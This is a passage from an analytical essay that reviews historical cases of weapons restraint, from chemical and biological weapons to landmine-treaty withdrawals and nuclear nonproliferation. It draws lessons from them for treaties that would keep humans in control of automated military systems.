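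Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each could bomb the other's cities, and each threatened to answer gas with gas. German officials also wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents of their own. Japan's conduct fits this explanation. It used gas repeatedly in China, whose forces could not reply in kind, but not systematically against American troops.

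Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence alone does not explain why states refrained from using gas. They cite wars in which one side could have used it without fear of the same in return, such as the Korean War and the French war in Algeria. Their most striking example is the Pacific campaign, where the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, although it would have been very effective. They overstate the case slightly in writing that there was no threat of retaliation, since Japan could have used more gas against America's Chinese allies. They also ask why fear of retaliation stopped gas attacks but not firebombing or submarine attacks on merchant ships, which both sides had equal reason to dread. They answer that two decades of treaties and public argument had already marked gas as a weapon that civilised states should not use. Richard Price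 develops this account in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997).

In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the habits and beliefs of the armed forces. Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. States had tried to restrict all three before the Second World War, but only the restraint on gas lasted. The submarine rules were at least as explicit as the ban on gas, so the strength of the rule alone cannot explain the difference. Legro attributes it to each armed service's settled idea of how to fight. The German navy had long seen submarines as a way to sink merchant ships, and Britain's air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. Neither country's army saw gas as part of its way of war. German officers planned to win by rapid movement, and gas would have slowed their own troops.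 They had therefore neglected to prepare for gas warfare and advised against it when leaders showed an interest.

Price and Tannenwald reply that this lack of preparation needs explaining. They argue that legal and moral opposition kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon during the 1920s and 1930s. This is plausible, but armies also had practical reasons to dislike gas. It drifts with the wind, burdens supply lines and loses much of its effect against troops with masks. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge these drawbacks but answer that militaries still judged gas useful on many occasions.

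The threat of retaliation, the norm and military habit all discouraged the use of gas in the European war, so that war cannot settle this dispute. Other wars make it a little easier to separate their effects. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both were parties to the protocol. In both wars the victim at first had little or no ability to retaliate in kind, and the norm did not prevent the attacks. It did affect how governments talked about them. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war, and then claimed to support the general rule. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In Price and Tannenwald's view, the norm had long protected industrial states from one another much more than it protected anyone else.

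If Legro is right, governments that want to keep people in charge of targeting should worry about what their armed forces practise in peacetime. An army that has trained for years with automatic engagement will find it hard to fight any other way, even if its government has agreed to a rule against it.

### Biological weapons

The United States ended its 25-year-old biological weapons programme just as the weapons were becoming usable, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons". Over the next three years the government destroyed its entire stockpile, although it continued research on defences.

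Nixon had several reasons to overrule the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to keep an offensive biological weapons capability. Biological weapons act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. At home, the government faced criticism over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) introduces a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The weapons' limited military value was probably the most important reason, because it meant Nixon could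 act on the others without giving up much.

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, a few months before Nixon's announcement. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no means of checking compliance.

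At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme as a whole grew to include 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Soviet aircraft could not deliver these agents to the continental United States, so Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

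The Soviet leaders may have had some reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. They apparently didn't inform other parts of the government, and ended the operation by mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false reports had not influenced the Soviet decision. But the Central Committee documents that researchers have obtained date only from 1986 onwards, so the Soviet leaders' reasoning in 1971 remains uncertain.

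The case is a clear example of what can happen without verification. In October 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect, a senior Soviet scientist defected and gave Britain and the United States detailed evidence of the programme. The two governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Gorbachev knew of the programme and denied that it existed.

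Promises from Russia's leaders did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he kept the military officials who had run it in their posts. Later that year Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then let the talks on access drag on until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the main laboratories remained closed. A government's pledge to keep people in charge of its weapons could fail in the same way if the officials responsible for the weapons did not want to carry it out.

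The United States did not resume making biological weapons after it learned of the Soviet programme, as the model in the previous section predicts for a state that loses little by holding back alone. Soviet leaders evidently judged the value of the same weapons differently, so they pursued them in secret.

### Missile defence

A defence against ballistic missiles might save millions of lives, and the US Army and many members of Congress wanted one. The Soviet Union had begun building interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s. But by the end of that decade many American officials doubted that a defence could keep up with offensive missiles, because an attacker could put several warheads on each missile or add decoys for less money than the defender would need to counter them. Each side also had reason to fear that the other might strike first and then use its defences to stop a weakened retaliation.

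Domestic opposition made the American programme vulnerable. People living near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes, and the government moved the sites away from cities. In 1969 the new plan, Safeguard, survived in the Senate by a single vote.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and the two governments reduced this to one site each in 1974. Satellites made the treaty possible because they could detect the very large radars that missile defence needed, which took years to build. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its work from them. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted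 for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. Because the satellites found the radar well before it could affect the military balance, the United States could safely stay in the treaty while it disputed the radar.

The Safeguard missile defence system was highly automated, so a treaty that kept missile defence small also limited how much was delegated to machines. The negotiators preserved some human control by limiting radars and launchers that satellites could count, although this was not their aim. This approach works only when an automated system depends on large, distinctive equipment.

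The treaty's limit on missile defences lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Verification was still working, but the Soviet Union had disappeared, and American officials had become more concerned about a small attack by a country such as North Korea, which a limited defence might stop. Supporters of missile defence had also gained strength in Congress during the 1990s, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences right away. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade American defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal. Russia would probably have modernised its forces in any case, so it is hard to say how much of this the withdrawal caused.

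### The neutron bomb

In the 1970s NATO's commanders feared that Soviet tank armies could overrun West Germany. NATO already had nuclear weapons to use against them, but these would have destroyed the towns it was defending. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that produced less blast and more radiation. It could kill tank crews through their armour while doing less damage to nearby buildings. The US Army wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery shells.

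The *Washington Post* revealed the plan for the neutron bomb in June 1977. Critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. A more serious objection was that leaders might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon that did less damage, and so might start a nuclear war they would otherwise have avoided. Egon Bahr, a prominent member of West Germany's governing party, called the bomb a perversion of thought. More than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it, and the Soviet Union ran a large propaganda campaign.

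President Jimmy Carter did not want to produce the neutron bomb unless European governments first agreed to accept it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept it only if at least one other country on the continent did too. Officials had nearly arranged a compromise when Carter backed out, and in April 1978 he announced that he was postponing production. Schmidt, who had defended the weapon against members of his own party, was furious. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later described Carter as uneasy about the weapon and unwilling to bear the blame for it alone.

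In this case, the allies unexpectedly restrained their nuclear protector, rather than being restrained by its guarantee. They could do this because the weapon had no purpose unless they allowed it on their territory. Allies could similarly restrain a large power that wants to station automated systems with them, but they have no comparable hold over software that runs in the power's own command centres.

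A change of president was enough to reverse the decision on production. Carter approved the production of some components later in 1978, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered the army to assemble the warheads and store them in the United States. European opposition had not changed, and the warheads never went to Europe. The United States retired them after the Cold War.

### Blinding lasers

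By the early 1990s several armed forces were developing portable lasers that could damage eyes at long range. Such a weapon would be silent and accurate, and could disable gunners, drivers or pilots. The US Army was working on a rifle-mounted laser meant mainly for use against optical sights, but it could also blind anyone looking through them. A Chinese company offered a blinding laser for sale at an arms fair in 1995.

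Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned since the 1980s against lasers designed to blind people permanently. They argued that the cruelty of permanent blindness outweighed any military gain. The Pentagon resisted at first. Opponents then gained support among American legislators and human rights groups, and officers had to consider that their own soldiers would eventually face the same weapons. In September 1995 the Defense Department announced that it would not use such lasers. The following month, governments adopted a protocol that banned their use and transfer, and the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser.

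The protocol covers only lasers that are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, which can also injure eyes, and continued to develop lasers that dazzle people temporarily. This narrow definition made agreement easier because armies had to give up very little. It also makes a weapon's legality depend on what its designers intended, and no inspections establish this.

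No army is known to have systematically blinded enemy soldiers since states banned blinding lasers. The ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads, but it is weak evidence that they can resist competitive pressure. Ordinary weapons could put the same soldiers out of action, and no state has yet faced a war in which blinding lasers looked decisive. Faster targeting is harder to give up because it makes nearly every other weapon more effective.

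### What a single case can show

One case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. The naval and missile-defence treaties show that rivals can limit weapons that matter to them, and the biological weapons convention shows that governments will sign a ban they cannot verify. A detailed history can also establish the order of events. If Congress demanded a naval conference before the president called one, public pressure could have caused the conference. If a government announces its principles only after cancelling a weapon for other reasons, those principles did not cause the cancellation.

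A single case is much weaker at separating causes that occurred together. Nobody can rerun the Second World War without the Geneva Protocol, or Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons without nuclear weapons. A handful of cases also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because historians write more about treaties and dramatic reversals than about weapons that every state adopted without debate. States that decided not to build nuclear weapons add many more cases, and comparing many of them can partly correct for this.

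Changes within a case are often more informative than the case as a whole. Battleships were as visible in 1936 as in 1922, so their visibility cannot explain why the Washington Naval Treaty ended. Similarly, satellites could still observe missile defences in 2002, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended. Verification may have been necessary to both treaties, but it was not enough to preserve them once one side wanted to leave. The best evidence comes from cases where danger suddenly increases for some members of a treaty but not others, as has recently happened with the ban on anti-personnel mines.

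### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine already attacks without a human decision. Once a soldier has armed it, anyone who steps on it sets it off, whether soldier or child. Armies value mines because they cost little and slow attackers down, but mines keep killing after a war ends. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

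In the 1990s campaigners, the Red Cross and a group of mostly small and medium-sized states persuaded many governments that the harm anti-personnel mines did to civilians outweighed their military benefit. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, storage and transfer of these mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The United States stayed out because it wanted to keep mines available for the defence of South Korea, but the norm against them still seems to have influenced its conduct. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for many years the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, transferred none of the prohibited kind and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

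Finland and Poland, which both border Russia, joined the landmine ban treaty late. Finland became a party in 2012, and Poland followed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025), Finland then destroyed a million mines by August 2015 and Poland more than a million by April 2016. These were substantial sacrifices, although Europe was then mostly at peace.

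Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the assessment of mines' military value. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how Russian forces built a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Dense minefields along the line slowed Ukrainian units, exposed them to artillery and drones, and played a significant part in stopping the offensive. This is strong evidence that mines are useful to a defender, but weaker evidence about the mines the treaty bans, because the paper discusses mines in general and the treaty does not cover those designed to destroy vehicles.

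Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026. Each country linked its decision to the danger from Russia. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says that Finland had reassessed its defence needs and remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. Human Rights Watch argued that the harm to civilians would far outweigh any marginal military advantage. Delval and Rogers think that announcing the decision may help to deter Russia, though they offer no direct evidence that it has.

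The withdrawals are good evidence that a greater threat can overcome a norm. None of the five states had caught another member cheating, and Russia had never been bound by the treaty. All five belonged to NATO. Finland had accepted the ban before it joined the alliance in 2023 and abandoned it afterward. A formal promise of protection was not enough to keep these states in the treaty, and some of their governments may also have doubted that help would arrive quickly. But threat does not explain everything, since Norway stayed in the treaty even though it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO. Its border with Russia is short and remote, but its leaders also had more reason to regard the norm as their own because Norway had hosted the negotiations that produced the ban.

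The norm has held for most other members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined, and ABC News counts 162 states that are still bound. The remaining members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals, wording that New Zealand and four Latin American states considered too mild. No one imposed a serious penalty. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also removed geographic limits on American use of mines. Frightened governments were evidently willing to accept the political consequences of breaking the norm.

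The treaty's exit rules affected when Ukraine's neighbours left. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but a member that is fighting a war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which has used mines against Russian forces, could not withdraw. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Delval and Rogers argue that Ukraine's difficulty helps to explain why its neighbours left while they could still do so lawfully. The wartime clause is meant to keep members bound when restraint matters most, but it gave exposed states a reason to leave before war reached them. States negotiating a treaty on human control of weapons would face the same choice. If members could leave during a war, the treaty would offer little protection, but if they could not, those closest to a dangerous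 rival might never join or might leave at the first sign of trouble.

A state that leaves a treaty needs time to rebuild the weapons it destroyed. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report, describes the army's plan to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million. In October 2026 the army was still finding out which companies might make them, and it hoped that production would start in 2028. Finland's neighbours will therefore have years of warning before it replaces the mines it destroyed. A state that had agreed only to leave an automatic firing mode switched off could turn it back on in a day.

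## Comparisons across many weapons and many states

Comparing many cases can reveal patterns that a single history can't, but the results depend heavily on which cases researchers choose. Researchers who study only the weapons that states gave up cannot explain why states kept others. Some researchers have surveyed many technologies, both military and civilian. Others have focused on nuclear weapons and asked why most states that could have built them did not.

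### Surveys of many technologies

Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their summary has 44 entries, each covering something rulers or governments tried to limit by decree, treaty or tacit understanding. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if a few states broke the rule. Their verdicts fall into four groups.

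| Outcome | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 29 | Expanding bullets, nuclear weapons on the seabed, cluster munitions |
| Held for a time, then ended | 6 | Size of navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned, concealed and fire-tipped weapons in ancient India |

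In their account, states are more willing to give up a weapon if they find it horrible and gain little from it. A limit works best if it draws a clear line, needs only a few states to agree, and lets each of them see whether the others are complying. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but nuclear-armed states have kept them because nothing else is as effective. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter very little, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and honored informal understandings.

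The history of land mines offers some support for the idea that arms agreements work better when they draw a clear line. Scharre and Lamberth judge that a 1980 agreement restricting how armies could use mines failed, and that the complete ban of 1997 was generally successful. Both agreements covered the same weapon, so the simpler rule may explain the difference. But the 1997 ban may also have done better because the largest military powers never joined it.

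A rule also lasts longer if states are unlikely to break it by mistake. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of the air war between Britain and Germany, in which both sides at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A rule against automatic firing would carry a similar risk, because a rival could not easily tell a malfunction from a deliberate breach.

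Scharre and Lamberth judge some cases generously. They list the neutron bomb as a success for tacit cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the United States built it and European opposition kept it out of Europe. Four other successes kept weapons out of Antarctica and off the moon and the seabed, and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. Weapons had limited military use in all of these places. The figure of 29 therefore overstates how often states have given up something they badly wanted.

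Maas provides a broader survey, listing about 160 candidate cases in which someone delayed a technology, declined to develop it or abandoned it afterwards. Maas selects cases where someone appears to have held back, and uses personal judgement to rate how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI. Maas warns that many cases need much more investigation.

The reasons for holding back from a technology vary widely. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas describes how English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Maas concludes that states and other actors have held back more often than their interests alone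 would predict. His list cannot establish this, because it doesn't count the tempting technologies that people adopted.

Maas also suggests that some projects were easier to stop because their path to success was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Others were easier to stop because they belonged to a single institution or aroused public aversion. Maas thinks these features are weak or missing in AI. That is true of AI in general, but less so of automated nuclear launch, which has no commercial use and would belong to one part of one government.

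The AI Impacts project finds possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picks the promising ones. It asks the same questions about each case, including how much value people gave up by not pursuing a technology and what stopped them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations, all civilian: geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate), nuclear power in countries that restricted it, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The estimated losses are huge, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion for the lack of such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic alone. Weapons appear only in a list of plausible cases that the project has not investigated.

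AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong restraint, especially when combined with enforced regulations. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might have been fined and lost its standing among doctors. Regulators also tend to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. In an army, the blame could easily fall the other way, on an officer who insisted on a slow human check and then lost a battle.

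The main doubt about these three cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Faster vaccine approval would have benefited society greatly, but it might have earned the manufacturers little extra. A state that automates its air defences keeps most of the military benefit, so it faces a stronger temptation than the manufacturers did.

### Japan's firearms

Maas includes Japan's retreat from firearms, as do Scharre and Lamberth, but it may not have happened the way most accounts describe. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case well known with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese armies adopted guns in the sixteenth century, and tens of thousands of soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took control of the country in 1603, then moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few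 guns. According to Perrin, the Japanese went back to the sword for more than two centuries, which he took as proof that people can control technology.

An early reviewer, in *A Giant Step Back* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), enjoyed the story but doubted that it proved much, since it took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace.

Historians of Japan have since raised the more basic objection that guns remained common. Drawing on Japanese research, Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, in southern Japan, owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors only 200. Villagers used them mostly to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. The government's "sword hunt" of 1588 had ordered villagers to hand over all their weapons, but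 in practice officials cared mainly about who could carry swords, because a sword marked a man's rank.

The shoguns ordered few new guns for their armies, but they may not have had much temptation to resist. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy quotes the historian Conrad Totman's verdict that "Guns went out of style because war ended". Scharre and Lamberth offer much the same explanation, although they call the case one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. They contrast Japan with England, where Henry VIII limited guns to the wealthy in 1523 but opened ownership to every male aged 16 or over when England went to war with France twenty years later. Japan faced no comparable foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853, and its government then modernised its forces within a few decades. If guns offered Japan's rulers little advantage during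 the long peace, neglecting them was not restraint in the sense used here.

Enomoto does describe restraint, but in how people used guns rather than in whether they owned them. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. Lords and villagers generally avoided shooting at each other, even during uprisings, when villagers fired guns only as signals. This resembles a rule on human control more closely than Perrin's story does, because people kept a dangerous technology and limited what they did with it. But they did so under a government that could punish them, and rival states have no such authority above them. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water.

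The story has also spread from one survey to the next. Enomoto found that writers on arms control had relied on Perrin and one another instead of on Japanese historians. A long list of cases can therefore repeat the same error several times, and the repetitions can look like independent confirmation.

### States that could have built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because their military value is beyond doubt and many states had the means to build them. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have them within a few decades. Ten countries have built them, and nine have them today, since South Africa dismantled its own. Maas estimates that 31 to 38 states undertook or considered a programme, so most of them never built a bomb.

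Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, examined this record statistically. They divided the path to the bomb into exploring the option, pursuing it seriously and acquiring a weapon. They used hazard models to estimate the chance that a state would reach each stage in a given year if it had not already done so. Their data include states that never showed any interest, so the study is not limited to states that succeeded. States were more likely to move towards a bomb if they had the industrial means, faced military rivals, lacked a great power's protection and traded relatively little with the rest of the world.

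Later studies have supported parts of this picture. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that security guarantees made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Study after study had found that democracies and dictatorships differed little in their pursuit of nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) argue in *Making it Personal* that the important difference is among dictatorships, where rulers who personally dominate their governments are more likely to pursue the bomb because few people around them can object. But in 2016 Mark Bell retested many of the proposed causes and found that few held up across different statistical methods. Statistical studies are much better at showing that a pattern exists than at identifying what produced it.

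Historians and political scientists have tried to answer that second question by studying a few countries in detail. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared nine states in East Asia and the Middle East. Solingen argues that leaders who depended on exports and foreign investment avoided the bomb because it would have frightened away trading partners. Leaders who relied on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist support had less to lose. This fits the contrast between Japan and North Korea. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had American protection for much of the period, so trade may not fully explain their restraint.

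Maria Rost Rublee emphasises norms in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), a study of Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. In the 1950s many officials saw nuclear weapons as something any modern power would have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, helped to change this by making the bomb a sign of irresponsibility. Rublee argues that some leaders came to believe this, while others went along because they did not want to be outcasts. Outside observers have difficulty telling these two groups apart.

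In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by states' security. The book opens with a remark by a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." In their theory, a state builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat without a reliable ally and can finish the work before an enemy attacks its facilities. States that are safe or well protected do not want nuclear weapons, and weak states without protection may want them but cannot get them. If this is right, some of the states that went without the bomb were not showing restraint.

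Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) adds that protecting an ally gives a state power over it. An ally that relies on foreign troops for its defence has to take threats to withdraw them seriously. Gerzhoy's main example is West Germany.

### Sweden, West Germany and South Korea

Sweden was a neutral country near the Soviet Union, with no formal ally and a strong nuclear industry. Its supreme commander called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first sympathetic. But the governing Social Democrats were deeply divided, and their women's organisation was firmly opposed. Erlander's government postponed the decision while researchers continued work that kept the option open. During the delay, officers began to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other weapons they wanted. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation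 Treaty in 1968. Some Swedish officials also expected American help in a war, but the United States had made no formal promise, and domestic division and competing military priorities explain the timing better.

West Germany had a clear promise of American protection but still looked for alternatives. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pledged not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil. Three years later his government began secret talks with France and Italy about developing them together, partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement after returning to power in France in 1958. The United States then offered West Germany a larger voice in NATO's nuclear planning, while American officials made it clear that whether their troops stayed would depend on what Bonn did. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation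 Treaty in 1969, soon after Willy Brandt's government took office. American pressure had narrowed the choices, but Brandt's party was also more willing to accept the treaty than earlier governments had been.

South Korea is the clearest case of an ally reacting to a change in protection. In 1971 President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from the country. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials found out and warned that South Korea could lose the alliance and American support for its civilian reactors. Park cancelled the purchase in early 1976. When President Jimmy Carter announced plans in 1977 to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, South Koreans began to discuss the bomb again. Carter later suspended the withdrawal.

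### How far a nuclear guarantee explains abstention

A nuclear guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a state from building nuclear weapons. Sweden had no guarantee and still gave up the option, while Britain and France built nuclear weapons as members of NATO. A guarantee works best on an ally that depends heavily on its protector, and it works partly because the protector can threaten to withdraw it. South Korea gave up the French plant because it stood to lose its protection, which already looked less certain than before.

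This is why recent doubts about the United States matter. Early in 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, said Germany should discuss nuclear protection with Britain and France. In March President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate about extending French deterrence to other European countries, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Merz said he had begun talks with Macron. These leaders mostly sought a second protector or a larger role in existing arrangements, rather than announcing plans for their own bombs. This supports the view that allies see a guarantee as a substitute for their own weapons, since doubts about one guarantee led them to seek another.

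Polls in 2025 found that about three quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. The government did not adopt that policy, but in November 2025 it obtained American support for a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel. The United States had forced Park to give up reprocessing in 1976. A country that can reprocess fuel could build a bomb more quickly if American protection failed.

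An ally that doubts its protector's guarantee is more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because it has more reason to arm and less to lose if the protector threatens to leave. This outcome is not inevitable, because a state that starts a nuclear programme still has to survive the years before it has a weapon, and trade, domestic opposition and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still discourage it.

### Problems with the comparisons

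Maas and AI Impacts look for cases in which someone held back, so their lists can suggest causes of restraint but can't test them. For example, if the public opposed the technology in 16 of 20 cases of restraint, but also opposed 80% of the technologies that states went on to adopt, then states were no more likely to hold back when the public objected. Scharre and Lamberth include failed attempts to limit weapons, which makes some comparison possible. But they leave out weapons that nobody tried to limit, such as the machine gun, and those are likely to be the ones that states valued most.

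The political scientist James Morrow avoided this problem by starting with wars instead of successes. Lamberth and Scharre report that he examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." This is stronger evidence than any list of successful treaties, but it concerns conduct during war, when the pressure is greatest, not what states choose to build in peacetime.

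The number of independent cases is also smaller than the totals. Eight of Scharre and Lamberth's 44 entries involve rules from the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, and later bans often copied earlier ones. The nuclear studies contain thousands of observations, one for each country in each year, but only ten countries ever acquired the bomb. Their decisions were linked. Pakistan, for example, sought nuclear weapons largely because of India. The same American policy also restrained many US allies.

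The hardest problem is that several conditions for restraint tend to occur together. Japan has an American guarantee, an economy that depends on trade, a public that remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and international inspectors in its nuclear plants. Any of these might explain why it has no nuclear weapons. *Why Do States Build*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, treats security, domestic politics and norms as pressures that act on a state at the same time. This approach is sensible as a description but makes it harder to tell which pressure mattered.

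As with the naval and missile-defence treaties, changes within a single case are more helpful. South Korea's economy and politics changed too little between 1970 and 1976 to explain why Park started a nuclear programme and then gave up its most important purchase, but American protection and threats did change. This is the best evidence in the group that alliances affect nuclear decisions, although it comes from one very dependent ally.

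The reasons governments offer protection may also distort the statistics. If the United States protects the states in the most danger, its guarantee will look less effective than it is, because those states have more reason to want nuclear weapons. If it protects only states that agree not to seek them, the guarantee will look more effective than it is.

### Whether alliances would restrain automation

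A nuclear guarantee discourages an ally from building its own bomb because the guarantee serves the same purpose. Few forms of automation have such a substitute. An ally can rely on American missiles to deter a nuclear attack, but it still needs to shoot down drones and find targets if a war begins. South Korea was still under American protection in the 2000s when one of its companies developed a sentry gun for the border with the North. The gun could reportedly fire without an operator's approval, though officials said that a person would decide whether to fire.

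The protector would also have to want its allies to show restraint. The United States opposed most allies' efforts to get nuclear weapons partly because an ally that had them could draw it into a nuclear war. It would have the same reason to object if Britain or France automated nuclear launches. Its interests are different in air defence and targeting, where it wants allied forces to keep pace with its own.

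Shared systems could therefore spread delegation. Every country that buys Patriot gets its automatic mode. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, American software that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets, for its operational headquarters. An army that slowly checked every proposal from such a system could delay a coalition, and its partners might press it to relax its rules.

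The history of civilian nuclear aid offers a partial parallel. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries to supply nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. But Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, because they attract outside attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Sharing military software could similarly give allies the means to automate while giving the supplier leverage over them. The United States, for instance, could deliver a system that always requires human approval and refuse to update it if an ally altered it.

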